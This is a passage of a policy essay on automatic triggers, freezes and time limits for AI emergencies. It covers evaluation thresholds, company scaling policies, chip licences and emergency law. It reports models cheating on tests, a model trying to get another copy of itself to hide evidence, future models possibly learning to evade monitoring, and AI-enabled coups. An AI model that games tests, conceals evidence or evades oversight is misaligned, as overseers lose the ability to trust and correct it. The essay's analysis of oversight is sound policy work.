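Each rule also has a weakness. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so a laboratory that wants to stay below the threshold has less reason to train the model not to cheat. If cheating counts as success, the clause might freeze a model that had only found a bug in a test, although skill at getting around restrictions is also worrying. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so the clause would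 have to specify those too.

METR still used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. A rule based on one number can't include this kind of evidence.

A drafter could avoid part of the problem by giving the trigger a third outcome. Evaluators would score the model under both the strictest rule and the most lenient one. If both scores were above 24 hours, the run would freeze for ten days. If both were below, nothing would happen. If one was above and the other below, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, the run would freeze for three days while the evaluators repaired the tasks and tested again. The three-day freeze applies something like the "cannot rule out" standard, but only for as long as a retest takes.

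### Other things to measure

Task length is only one possible indicator. Three others would give an official different kinds of warning.

| Indicator | When it is available | How easily outsiders can check it | How a laboratory could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Days or weeks after the model exists | They need the model and an agreed scoring rule | Test late, or prompt the model badly |
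| Computing power | Before a large run starts | Fairly easily, from chips and electricity use | Split the run, or improve the software instead |
| Share of research led by AI | Whenever the company adds it up | With difficulty, from internal records | Have an employee approve each step |
| Unauthorized actions | Within minutes, if monitoring works | From logs, and sometimes from a victim | Look less carefully |

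Computing power is the easiest indicator to check. The EU's Code of Practice already mentions it, along with stages of development and user access, as a way to decide when companies should run lighter tests. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment whenever a model's "effective compute", which also counts better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a finished model. But raw computing power is a poor measure of danger, so it is more useful for scheduling tests than for triggering a halt. In a takeoff driven by software, models improve using the machines a company already has, so the indicator might hardly move.

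The share of research led by AI comes closest to measuring the feedback loop. Anthropic's own figure rose from 1% to 26% in five months of 2026, which would have been a useful early warning. But someone has to decide what counts as "led", and defining how much this work speeds up progress is just as hard. In February 2026, Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, then revised the definition in April and again in July.

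In the July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic considered a case where AI makes a large difference without visibly accelerating progress. Suppose new ideas are getting harder to find, and human researchers working alone would make half as much progress this year as last year. If AI doubles what they achieve, the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold that its own writers had to redefine twice in five months isn't ready to trigger an automatic response.

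Unauthorized actions, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, are the fastest of the four signals and the only one that shows a model doing something wrong rather than being able to. A lack of detected violations is hard to interpret, however. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, because the same monitoring would probably catch worse behavior. It said it could become more worried if it saw much less misbehavior from future models, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident OpenAI reported, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence.

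One serious incident can safely trigger a narrow response, such as stopping the agents involved, but a month without incidents should never count as proof that a model is safe. A clause that punished laboratories for the number of incidents they report would give them a reason not to look for incidents.

### When a company can rewrite its own rule

Anthropic's policy is also the best test so far of whether an if-then commitment binds the company that wrote it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

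Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its model is safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither commitment would apply if the laboratory in the invented case had this policy and its rival was a few weeks behind with weaker safeguards. A later revision added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice to Anthropic.

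Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to its thresholds, which had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

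The company also said that government action had been slow and that one firm might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Its main argument was that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

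These are serious reasons, and the argument about competition supports a law that binds every company at once. But Anthropic could have foreseen competitors just as easily in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company accountable for it. Both accounts can be true, since many people may have taken the policy as a firm promise even though its text allowed Anthropic to drop commitments.

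In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticizes the company for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. METR's policy director told TIME that without binary thresholds, danger could rise so gradually that nobody reacts.

Anthropic had softened the policy before. In October 2024 it turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without help into a "checkpoint" that would trigger more evaluation instead of automatically requiring stronger protections. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company gave reasons both times, and it may have been right. But both times, the company that would have had to meet the stricter rule also decided that it was too strict.

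Anthropic says that complying with the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. It has also held back when no pledge required it to. In November 2026 it postponed training its next model by six weeks to improve its security and safety work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident had prompted the delay. Such restraint is valuable, but officials can't plan around it because the company chooses when to pause and for how long.

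Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps govern the company. A law could require approval from someone outside the company. It could also apply a weaker threshold only to models whose training starts after the change, so that a company could not weaken the threshold as a model approached it. The old wording should stay public, as it does in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of safety goals the company has completed or changed.

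### Chips that stop unless somebody renews their licence

Even with a law that no company can rewrite, somebody at the laboratory has to carry out the freeze. An *expiring chip licence* would build the stop into the hardware, so that it wouldn't depend on laboratory staff. The chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid licence, and slows down or stops if nobody renews the licence before it runs out.

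The licence would be a short message naming the chip and the date its permission ends. An authority would sign it with a secret number called a private key. The chip would contain a matching public key, which it could use to check the signature but not to forge one. Because the chip's owner might set a computer's clock back, the licence could instead cover a fixed amount of computation, which the chip itself would count.

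The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal to renew it takes effect. If the authority renewed a 30-day licence yesterday, the laboratory can keep running its chips for another 29 days. If task length were doubling every 12 days, it could grow more than fivefold in that time. With a seven-day licence it could grow at most about 1.5 times, but a week-long fault at the licensing office could then shut down every chip that depends on it. An official who needs to stop a run today still has to order the laboratory to stop, so the licence is useful mainly against a laboratory that ignores the order.

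Most of the technical progress in 2025 and 2026 was on a simpler problem, finding out where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chipmaker Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

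Later events support Foster's account. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool to verify which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 processors.

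Locating a chip is much easier than controlling it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it connects. A location check can fail without much harm, but a licence check has to withstand owners who have the chip, years to work on it and a lot to gain. Hackers broke a similar lock in 2010, when they worked out the private key that Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software. They could do this because Sony had reused a number that should have been random each time.

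Anyone drafting a clause now should therefore plan for expiring licences as a future measure. The lock would have to be built into new chips, and a laboratory with enough older chips could carry on without it.

### Who holds the keys

Whoever holds the private key can stop every chip that depends on it by not signing new licences. A government with the key could renew the licences of its own computers and let those of a foreign ally, a hostile newspaper or an inconvenient company run out. The threat alone might get it what it wanted, so a government could use a power meant for stopping chips to control the people who depend on them.

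Leaving the key with the manufacturer would create other problems. Nvidia would have to cut off its own customers, and the government could order it to sign or not to sign. One of those customers, Megaspeed of Singapore, is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged chip smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

The power could be divided, because cryptography allows several bodies to hold parts of one key. If *n* bodies hold parts and any *k* of them can sign together, the number that must refuse in order to stop the chips is

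*n* − *k* + 1

If chips need signatures from three of five bodies to keep running, three refusals stop them. If all five must sign, any one body can stop the chips, much as one permanent member of the Security Council could restore the sanctions on Iran. If two signatures are enough, four bodies must refuse to stop the chips, and two corrupt ones could keep a dangerous project running. Requiring more signatures therefore makes a wrongful renewal harder but a wrongful stop easier.

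A divided key also has to stay secret in several places. A thief who collected enough parts could issue licences to anybody, and the authority might then have to replace the public key in every chip.

Courts would find a missing licence harder to deal with than a shutdown order. A laboratory can restart once a judge strikes down an order, but if nobody has signed a licence, the judge has to make somebody sign one, and the chips stay slow until then. Earlier, the best rule for a provisional hold seemed to be that it ends if the reviewer misses the deadline, but a lapsed licence keeps the restriction in place. The clause could reduce this problem by having the authority deposit spare signed licences with the court.

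### China's four phases

China already has a general framework for emergencies that could accommodate AI triggers. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, and in September 2025 a national standards committee known as TC260 issued guidelines that apply them to generative AI. Zhang and colleagues propose measures for each phase:

| Phase | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|
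| Prevention and preparedness | Developers set capability thresholds and plan a safety measure for each |
| Monitoring and early warning | Developers test models regularly, and cloud companies look for AI copying itself |
| Response and rescue | Developers restrict or suspend dangerous models and report to the authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigators find out what went wrong, and developers update their plans |

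The TC260 guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor. But existing Chinese AI rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes.

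Zhang and colleagues want to link the framework to if-then commitments. Providers of public AI services that can influence opinion must already register their models and pass a security assessment. Under the proposal, to register a model, they would also need a policy with several thresholds above its current abilities, and the model would have to pass tests for catastrophic risks. Crossing a threshold would automatically set off the planned measures, so nobody would have to invent a response during the crisis.

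This solves part of Anthropic's problem, because a developer that abandoned its policy could lose its registration. It also uses an existing checkpoint, so China wouldn't need a new agency. There is some precedent in a 2024 draft of China's security requirements, which told developers to watch for models that could copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological or chemical weapons.

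The main weakness is timing. Registration is tied to a model's public release, but a fast takeoff could happen inside a laboratory with a model that nobody outside has used. The official in the invented case would learn nothing from a registry until the company was ready to launch. To help her, the rule would have to apply when a laboratory starts using a model in its own research.

The tests would also be as ambiguous in China as elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on good tests and well-chosen thresholds, and may be less effective against unforeseen dangers. They also warn that self-policing can lead to underreporting. In one survey, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

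China's regulators have shown that they can move quickly without an automatic trigger. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent that can take actions on a user's computer, spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. The authorities soon restricted it at state-owned firms and government agencies over data security. Officials made that decision about a product that was already in wide use and whose risks they could see.

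### Which responses could be automatic

A response is reversible enough to be automatic if somebody can undo it within hours and the laboratory then loses little except time. A training run meets this condition fairly well, because laboratories regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. With the indicators described above, a drafter could write rules like these:

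| Trigger | Automatic response | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A run reaches a set amount of computing power | The laboratory tests the model | The evaluators report |
| An agent acts outside its test environment without permission | The agents involved stop, and their logs go to the official | A person restarts them |
| Scoring rules disagree about whether a model is over the limit | Training freezes for 3 days | The evaluators clear the model, or time runs out |
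| Every scoring rule puts the model over the limit | Training freezes for 10 days | The same |
| A large new model finishes training | The laboratory waits 14 days before using it for AI research | Time runs out |

The last rule copies the wait that Anthropic already observes. As a law, it would have an advantage over the other rules because nobody would have to interpret a test score. A laboratory could still argue about when training "finishes", so the rule should define that date as the first use of the model for anything except testing.

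Each extra trigger adds false alarms. At the error rate assumed earlier, four indicators would produce about four a year. A laboratory could handle four extra rounds of testing a year but not four ten-day freezes, so only the most reliable indicator should trigger the longer freezes.

Some responses that look reversible have lasting effects. Switching off a model that the public already uses interrupts work at hospitals and businesses, and switching it back on doesn't repair the harm done in the meantime. Letting the licences of one training cluster lapse could be an automatic penalty for defying a freeze, but doing the same to every chip in a country would need a human decision, and probably a vote.

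Even a freeze that does no technical damage can cause a company to fall behind its rivals. If its closest rival is two months behind, a three-day freeze uses up 5% of its lead, and a six-week freeze uses up 70%. This is a good reason to keep automatic freezes short and to favour rules that delay every American company equally, such as the 14-day wait. American companies would still lose time to those beyond the law's reach. Mathur cites Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, so each 14-day wait would use up roughly 4% to 8% of that lead.

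## Making emergency powers end

A three-day freeze does a laboratory little harm if it ends on time, but many temporary powers have lasted for years or decades. A government can renew them repeatedly, broaden what counts as the emergency, or rely on a rule that keeps them in force unless the legislature acts. An automatic measure can also continue because nobody has the authority to lift it.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) compared such rules in *The Emergency Constitution*. Israel's parliament can declare an emergency for at most a year but can renew it indefinitely by a simple majority, and the country has been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Germany's "state of defence", which covers armed attack, continues until both houses of parliament vote to end it, so a deadlock keeps it in force. Canada's 30-day limit avoids that problem, but the draft AI Kill Switch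 Act has no expiry date.

Powers can also outlive an emergency that ends properly. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. Just before it ended two years later, parliament wrote milder versions of several of its powers into ordinary law. In India, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, emergency measures in 2018 and 2019, together with a constitutional change, effectively ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. An expiry date on the emergency could not have restored that autonomy.

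### Fifty years of the National Emergencies Act

Little, writing for History.com, reports that a US Senate committee in the 1970s found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and set rules for new ones. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that the President must announce an emergency publicly, that it lapses after a year by default, and that Congress has a procedure for ending it sooner.

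The President can easily avoid the yearly lapse, without a vote, by publishing a notice of renewal and sending it to Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists a renewal on 5 November 2025, which carried the 1979 emergency into its 47th year. Carter declared a second Iran emergency in April 1980. In January 1981 he revoked its trade prohibitions but left the emergency in effect.

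Most of the emergencies now in force support economic sanctions, and a President who let one lapse might have to unfreeze a hostile government's money. So the list is long partly because Congress never gave sanctions a better legal basis. But it also shows that a one-year term does little to limit a power if its holder can renew it alone.

Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the President can't veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill and presenting it to the President, who may veto it. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply. Ending an emergency against the President's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so 34 of the 100 senators can prevent it.

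This made the difference in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to get money for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, the House failed to override the veto, and the emergency continued. In 2023 Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency, but President Biden signed that resolution and had planned to end the emergency a month later anyway.

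The Act also requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. They ignored this duty for about forty years, which had no effect on the President's powers.

A drafter working under the US Constitution therefore can't give Congress a veto-proof way to stop an emergency. She can get nearly the same result by making the powers lapse unless Congress passes a law to continue them, because *Chadha* doesn't prevent a law from expiring. The Cato Institute proposes something similar for emergency economic programmes, which would need Congress's approval every year. If Congress had to vote separately on 48 emergencies a year, nearly one a week, members would probably approve most of them in bulk without reading much. The rule would work better for an AI clause because there should be few AI emergencies at a time.

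### Stretching the definition

WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* notes that US law has never defined a national emergency. Trump was able to declare one over a trade deficit that had lasted for decades. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that Trump's use of emergency powers exceeds that of his predecessors, and cites Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Without a definition, a President who wants to keep a power can give a new reason for it when the old one no longer applies.

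A government can also reinterpret the words that trigger a time limit. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a President who sends forces into "hostilities" to withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. President Obama began air strikes on Libya on 19 March 2011 and reported them to Congress two days later. The 60 days ended on 20 May without authorization, but the operation continued.

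The administration argued that by then the American part in the NATO campaign didn't amount to "hostilities". Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee that the mission was limited, no Americans had died, no ground troops were fighting, the risk of escalation was low, and the United States was using only modest force. Senior lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon reportedly disagreed. In June the House refused, on the same day, to authorize the operation and to cut off most of its funding. The operation ended on 31 October, 226 days after it began.

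Koh's reading was defensible, since the law doesn't define "hostilities" and earlier administrations had also read the word narrowly. But the people conducting the operation decided what the word meant, and no court stopped them.

An AI official could do the same with the word "hold". On the tenth day she might announce that the hold has ended and that the laboratory is now under "supervised conditions", which also forbid it from training the model. The laboratory could likewise call its next training run "fine-tuning". A clause can make both harder by looking at what an action does, whatever it is called. The time limit would then count every day when a government order prevents the laboratory from doing work it was doing before the alarm.

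### Emergencies and democratic decline

Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) found in *Autocratization by Decree* that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

Lührmann and Rooney described their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), when an earlier version of the study put the figure at 59%. They measured democracy with data from V-Dem, a project that draws on the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts. The data contained 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They matched these cases with records of declared emergencies and accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. Among the democracies where a serious decline coincided with an emergency, 86% eventually collapsed.

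"75% more likely" is a relative figure. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to erode in a given year, an emergency would raise that to 3.5%. Over ten years at those rates, the chance would rise from about 18% to about 30%. The 2% is only an illustration, but any realistic figure would leave most democracies intact after an emergency.

It is also hard to tell how much of the decline the emergencies caused. Turkey's President Erdoğan declared one after a failed coup in 2016. His government then jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 and closed 1,500 civil groups. The emergency powers clearly helped him do this, but the coup attempt and his ambitions would have threatened Turkish democracy anyway. A leader who is already undermining democracy may declare an emergency to help him continue, in which case the decline comes first. Experts may also give a country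 a lower democracy score partly because it declared an emergency, which would build some of the correlation into the data. In 2019 Lührmann and Rooney themselves wrote that emergencies "coincide" with decline.

Natural disasters offer a cleaner test, because a government can't cause an earthquake. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, studied them for that reason and found that disasters of similar severity killed more people where constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments were using disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Countries with different constitutions also differ in many other ways, so this isn't proof either, but it counts against assuming that more power produces a better response.

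Stricter rules don't automatically help. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, but unlawful declarations were also more likely where the constitution required a second chamber's approval. Governments that face more requirements may be more tempted to bypass them, or an extra requirement may simply give them one more rule to break.

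### Whether emergency powers only accumulate

Many critics think emergency powers work like a ratchet, with governments gaining power in each crisis and giving back only part of it afterwards. Bradley (2013) describes the worry that a government may opportunistically use a crisis to increase its power, and that the precedent may distort the law in normal times. The time limit on FISA's emergency wiretaps has grown, which is consistent with this view.

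Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule criticize the ratchet theory in *Accommodating Emergencies*, written after the September 11 attacks. They ask what mechanism would keep a power in place once the danger has passed, since a later legislature can repeal it. They doubt that people come to prefer the restrictions they have lived under. They also question whether a lasting increase in government power is always bad, since a country may keep a power because the crisis showed that it was useful. Some ratchets might also work towards more liberty.

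A strict ratchet also implies too much lost liberty. If every war had permanently reduced American liberties, few would be left by now. Britain's power to detain terrorism suspects without charge grew and then shrank. After bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, the government asked to hold suspects for up to 90 days. The House of Commons refused and allowed 28, subject to renewal every year. In January 2011 a new government let the 28-day limit lapse, and it fell back to 14. That was progress, but the limit had been seven days as recently as 2003.

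The American internment of people of Japanese descent during the Second World War supports both sides. The government closed the camps, President Ford formally rescinded the order behind them in 1976, and Congress compensated the survivors in 1988. But the Supreme Court did not disown its ruling in favour of the policy until 2018. In 2004, Ackerman warned that after another attack judges might extend that ruling to Arab Americans.

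Vermeule (2008) later made the question more precise by accepting that executives usually gain authority in an emergency and asking whether they get more than a rational legislature would choose to give them. This standard is fair but hard to apply, because people who disagree about the danger will disagree about the right amount of power.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that emergency powers only ever grow. In the British case, the power shrank when somebody had to ask parliament to renew it every year. The Iran emergency, which the President can renew alone, has never ended. Two cases aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the renewal rule matters a great deal.

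### How many bad renewals an emergency can survive

Suppose a legislature votes every month on an emergency that is no longer justified, and wrongly renews it 90% of the time. If the votes are independent, the chance that the emergency survives *n* of them is

0.9^*n*

Frequent votes make an emergency more likely to end, because the legislature only has to get one vote right. If it wrongly extends the emergency nine times out of ten, and the votes are independent, the emergency has a 28% chance of surviving 12 votes in a year. With a single vote a year, it would have a 90% chance.

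But the votes aren't independent. The same members vote each time, under the same party leaders and with evidence from the same officials. Suppose there is an even chance that the legislature is loyal and wrongly renews 99% of the time, or sceptical and does so 81% of the time. The average for the first vote is still 90%, but the emergency now lasts much longer:

| Number of votes | Chance of surviving if votes are independent | Chance of surviving with a loyal or sceptical legislature |
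|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 12 | 28% | 48% |
| 24 | 8% | 40% |

The second year of voting hardly helps, because a legislature that has renewed the emergency 12 times is almost certainly the loyal one and will renew it again. More frequent votes therefore help less than the simple formula implies, so a drafter also needs to change who can block a renewal or what evidence they see.

### Making each renewal harder

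Ackerman's solution is a "supermajoritarian escalator", which requires increasingly large majorities to extend an emergency. The executive could act alone for one week, or up to two if the legislature isn't in session. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. A two-month extension would then take 60% of the votes, the next two months 70%, and every later extension 80%. Government loyalists could pass the first vote by themselves, but would soon need opposition votes.

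The rising threshold makes it easier for sceptical members to oppose the emergency later. Few of them want to look weak by voting no soon after an attack, but a member who has already supported the emergency twice can oppose it the third time without seeming careless about security. Ackerman also expects the executive to use its powers more gently if it knows it will need its opponents' votes in a few months.

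The rule could make the executive more secretive for the same reason, so Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, along with immediate access to all documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the majority would choose the one it objected to least. He would also prevent a government from letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day with a simple majority. If the last renewal needed an 80% majority, a new emergency would need one too, and the requirement would fall only in two-month steps.

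The four thresholds also make justified emergencies harder to continue. Suppose an unjustified emergency would pass them with probabilities of 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and a justified one with probabilities of 98%, 95%, 85% and 70%. The unjustified emergency would pass all four less than 2% of the time, but the justified one would do so only 55% of the time. These figures are invented, but any threshold that blocks unjustified renewals will sometimes block justified ones.

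Other critics object to having a special emergency regime at all. Ackerman himself takes seriously the worry that once such a regime exists, officials will use it for moderate crises. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) replied to him in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, attacking the fashionable talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of grave peril.

South Africa adopted a simpler escalator after its experience of emergency rule under apartheid. Under section 37 of its constitution, as Ackerman describes it, an emergency ends after at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months. The first requires a simple majority, and every later one requires 60%.

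When Ackerman was writing, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without other parties' votes. In the 2024 election it won only 159 seats, so it would now need at least 81 votes from other parties. The same constitutional text provides a much stronger check than it did twenty years ago because no party dominates. A drafter should therefore test a threshold against the largest majority that one party is likely to win.

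South Africa also shows how a government can get around an escalator. During COVID-19 it declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of using section 37. The statute let a minister extend the measures a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and they lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. As with export letters and Lieu's bill, a strict procedure achieves little if the government can get the same powers through a looser one.

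### South Korea's six hours

Parliaments can move quickly when they have a clear right to act and a reason to use it. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. The military command then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and soldiers entered the Assembly's grounds. Some members climbed over fences to get in, while their staff blocked doorways with furniture.

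At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to demand an end to martial law. The demand needed 151 votes, a majority of the 300 seats, and the constitution required the President to comply. At about 4:30 a.m., six hours after declaring martial law, he announced that he was lifting it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

The members didn't need an investigation, because they could see that there was no war or uprising in the streets. They also had the votes, since the opposition controlled the Assembly. The soldiers held back, as many of them seemed reluctant to use force against politicians and civilians, and they didn't reach the chamber in time to stop the vote.

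A legislature voting on an AI emergency would lack the first of these advantages, because members can't see for themselves what a model can do. The clause could partly make up for this by requiring that all members receive the institute's rough finding as soon as the official does. It should also give a majority the right to meet and vote, remotely if necessary, without waiting for the government to call a session.

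### When thirty days is too long

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the restraint that mattered so much in Seoul. Anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Refusal matters much less if AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials and obey only one leader. They also worry that someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that others rely on, and that a small group might get exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattack or weapons design.

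An emergency clause could legally give a minister that exclusive access. Suppose she takes over a laboratory that can run a million copies of a model as capable as human experts. In 30 days, the copies could do as much work as one expert would in about 82,000 years. She could have them search other ministries' networks for weaknesses, prepare a case against every judge likely to rule against her, and write persuasive messages for each member of parliament. After 30 days she would be legally required to stop, but the people who have to enforce that requirement might no longer be able to.

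This is a possible future, not a description of current models, and much of that work might be useless to her. She would still need police officers to arrest people and engineers to keep the power on, at least until machines could replace them. But a fixed-term grant protects the public only while the holder remains weaker than those who can remove her, and nobody can promise that 30 days would be too short for that to change.

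Shortening the term helps, but even a week could be enough for the minister to gain an advantage if the model is good. Preventing exclusive access is probably more important. The clause could give the court and an opposition-led committee access to the same model, and require an outside body to record everything the minister asks the model to do. If those conditions can't be met in an emergency, switching the model off is safer, because then nobody can use it to gain an advantage.

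The legal terms discussed so far also look very different when capabilities grow quickly. The figures here use the growth formula from earlier, with task length as the measure:

| Term | Example | Growth at a four-month doubling | Growth at a 12-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Emergency wiretaps under FISA | 1.04 times | 1.5 times |
| 30 days | Canada's public order emergency | 1.2 times | 5.7 times |
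| 90 days | Poland's first emergency period | 1.7 times | 180 times |
| 1 year | The National Emergencies Act | 8 times | Over a billion times |

No real ability would keep doubling every 12 days for a year, so the last figure means only that an annual review would be useless. At the slower rate, a 30-day term is still reasonable because the model changes little in that time.

### When a freeze ends too soon

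A freeze can be dangerous if it expires before the institute finishes its work. Suppose the official halts a run for ten days, but the institute needs six weeks. If the law allows no extension, the run restarts on the eleventh day with the main question still open. The laboratory may even progress faster than before, because its researchers have used the freeze to improve their methods and plan what to do with the idle computers.

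Ackerman makes a related criticism of Poland's constitution, which allows an emergency of up to 90 days and a single extension of 60. Poland had good reason to be strict after its experience in the 1980s. But if the danger is still there on day 151, the government must either give up its emergency powers or break the law, and Ackerman thinks it will be tempted to break the law. He would always allow another extension, but require a larger majority to approve it.

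A drafter can also make a hold on a training run end gradually. After ten days, the official would lose her power to stop the run and the laboratory could resume training. For the next 20 days, however, the laboratory could not connect the model to the internet or use it in its own AI research, which are the riskiest uses. The clause must give this second stage a firm end too, or it will become the "supervised conditions" that an official could use to extend a hold forever.

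Controlling powers, such as a minister's authority over a laboratory, should have no second stage. If that authority lapses too early, the legislature can grant it again or the official can order a freeze, but if it lasts too long, there may be nobody left who can revoke it.

Ackerman's own trigger would come too late for an AI freeze to prevent the first disaster. He would allow an emergency only after an actual terrorist attack, because security services always have some frightening report that a politician can cite. That is a good reason to be suspicious of warnings, but his rule fits controlling powers better, such as the power to take over a laboratory. A legislature could withhold that power until a model has caused serious harm outside the laboratory, and rely on freezes before then.

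### Calendar dates, events and computing power

A calendar term is the easiest to enforce, because nobody can dispute the date. But how much can happen in ten days varies widely between emergencies. A drafter could instead tie the end of the emergency power to an event or to an amount of computing power.

An event-based term might end a hold when the institute clears the model or the laboratory repairs a particular fault. This matches the power to the danger much better than a date does, but it fails if the event never happens or if whoever benefits from the power can postpone it. One official wanted Fable 5 to wait until the government had strengthened its own security, a condition that carried both risks. A good end event is one the laboratory can bring about and an independent body can confirm.

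The third option measures time by how much computing has taken place. A law might let a laboratory continue its AI-run research under supervision but require a new review after every fixed amount of computing. If the laboratory then runs ten times as many AI researchers, the next review comes ten times sooner, whereas a review scheduled by calendar date would stay where it was.

But a term measured by computing power used is wrong for a freeze, because a frozen run uses none and the hold would never expire. The measure also does not account for improvements in software.

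An allowance of computing time is more promising as a limit on a government that has taken control of a model. Suppose a minister needs the model to find and repair flaws in the electricity grid. A 30-day grant of 10,000 chips would give her 7.2 million chip-hours. The legislature could instead approve 100,000 chip-hours, which the same chips would use up in ten hours. If the estimate was right, she would have enough for the repairs and much less left over for anything else. Somebody other than the minister would have to track how much she used, and the allowance would have to shrink as software improved.

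| What ends the power | Where it works best | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Short freezes, and the outer limit for every power | It arrives too early or too late |
| An event | Ending a freeze early once the model is safe | Nobody confirms it, or the official delays it |
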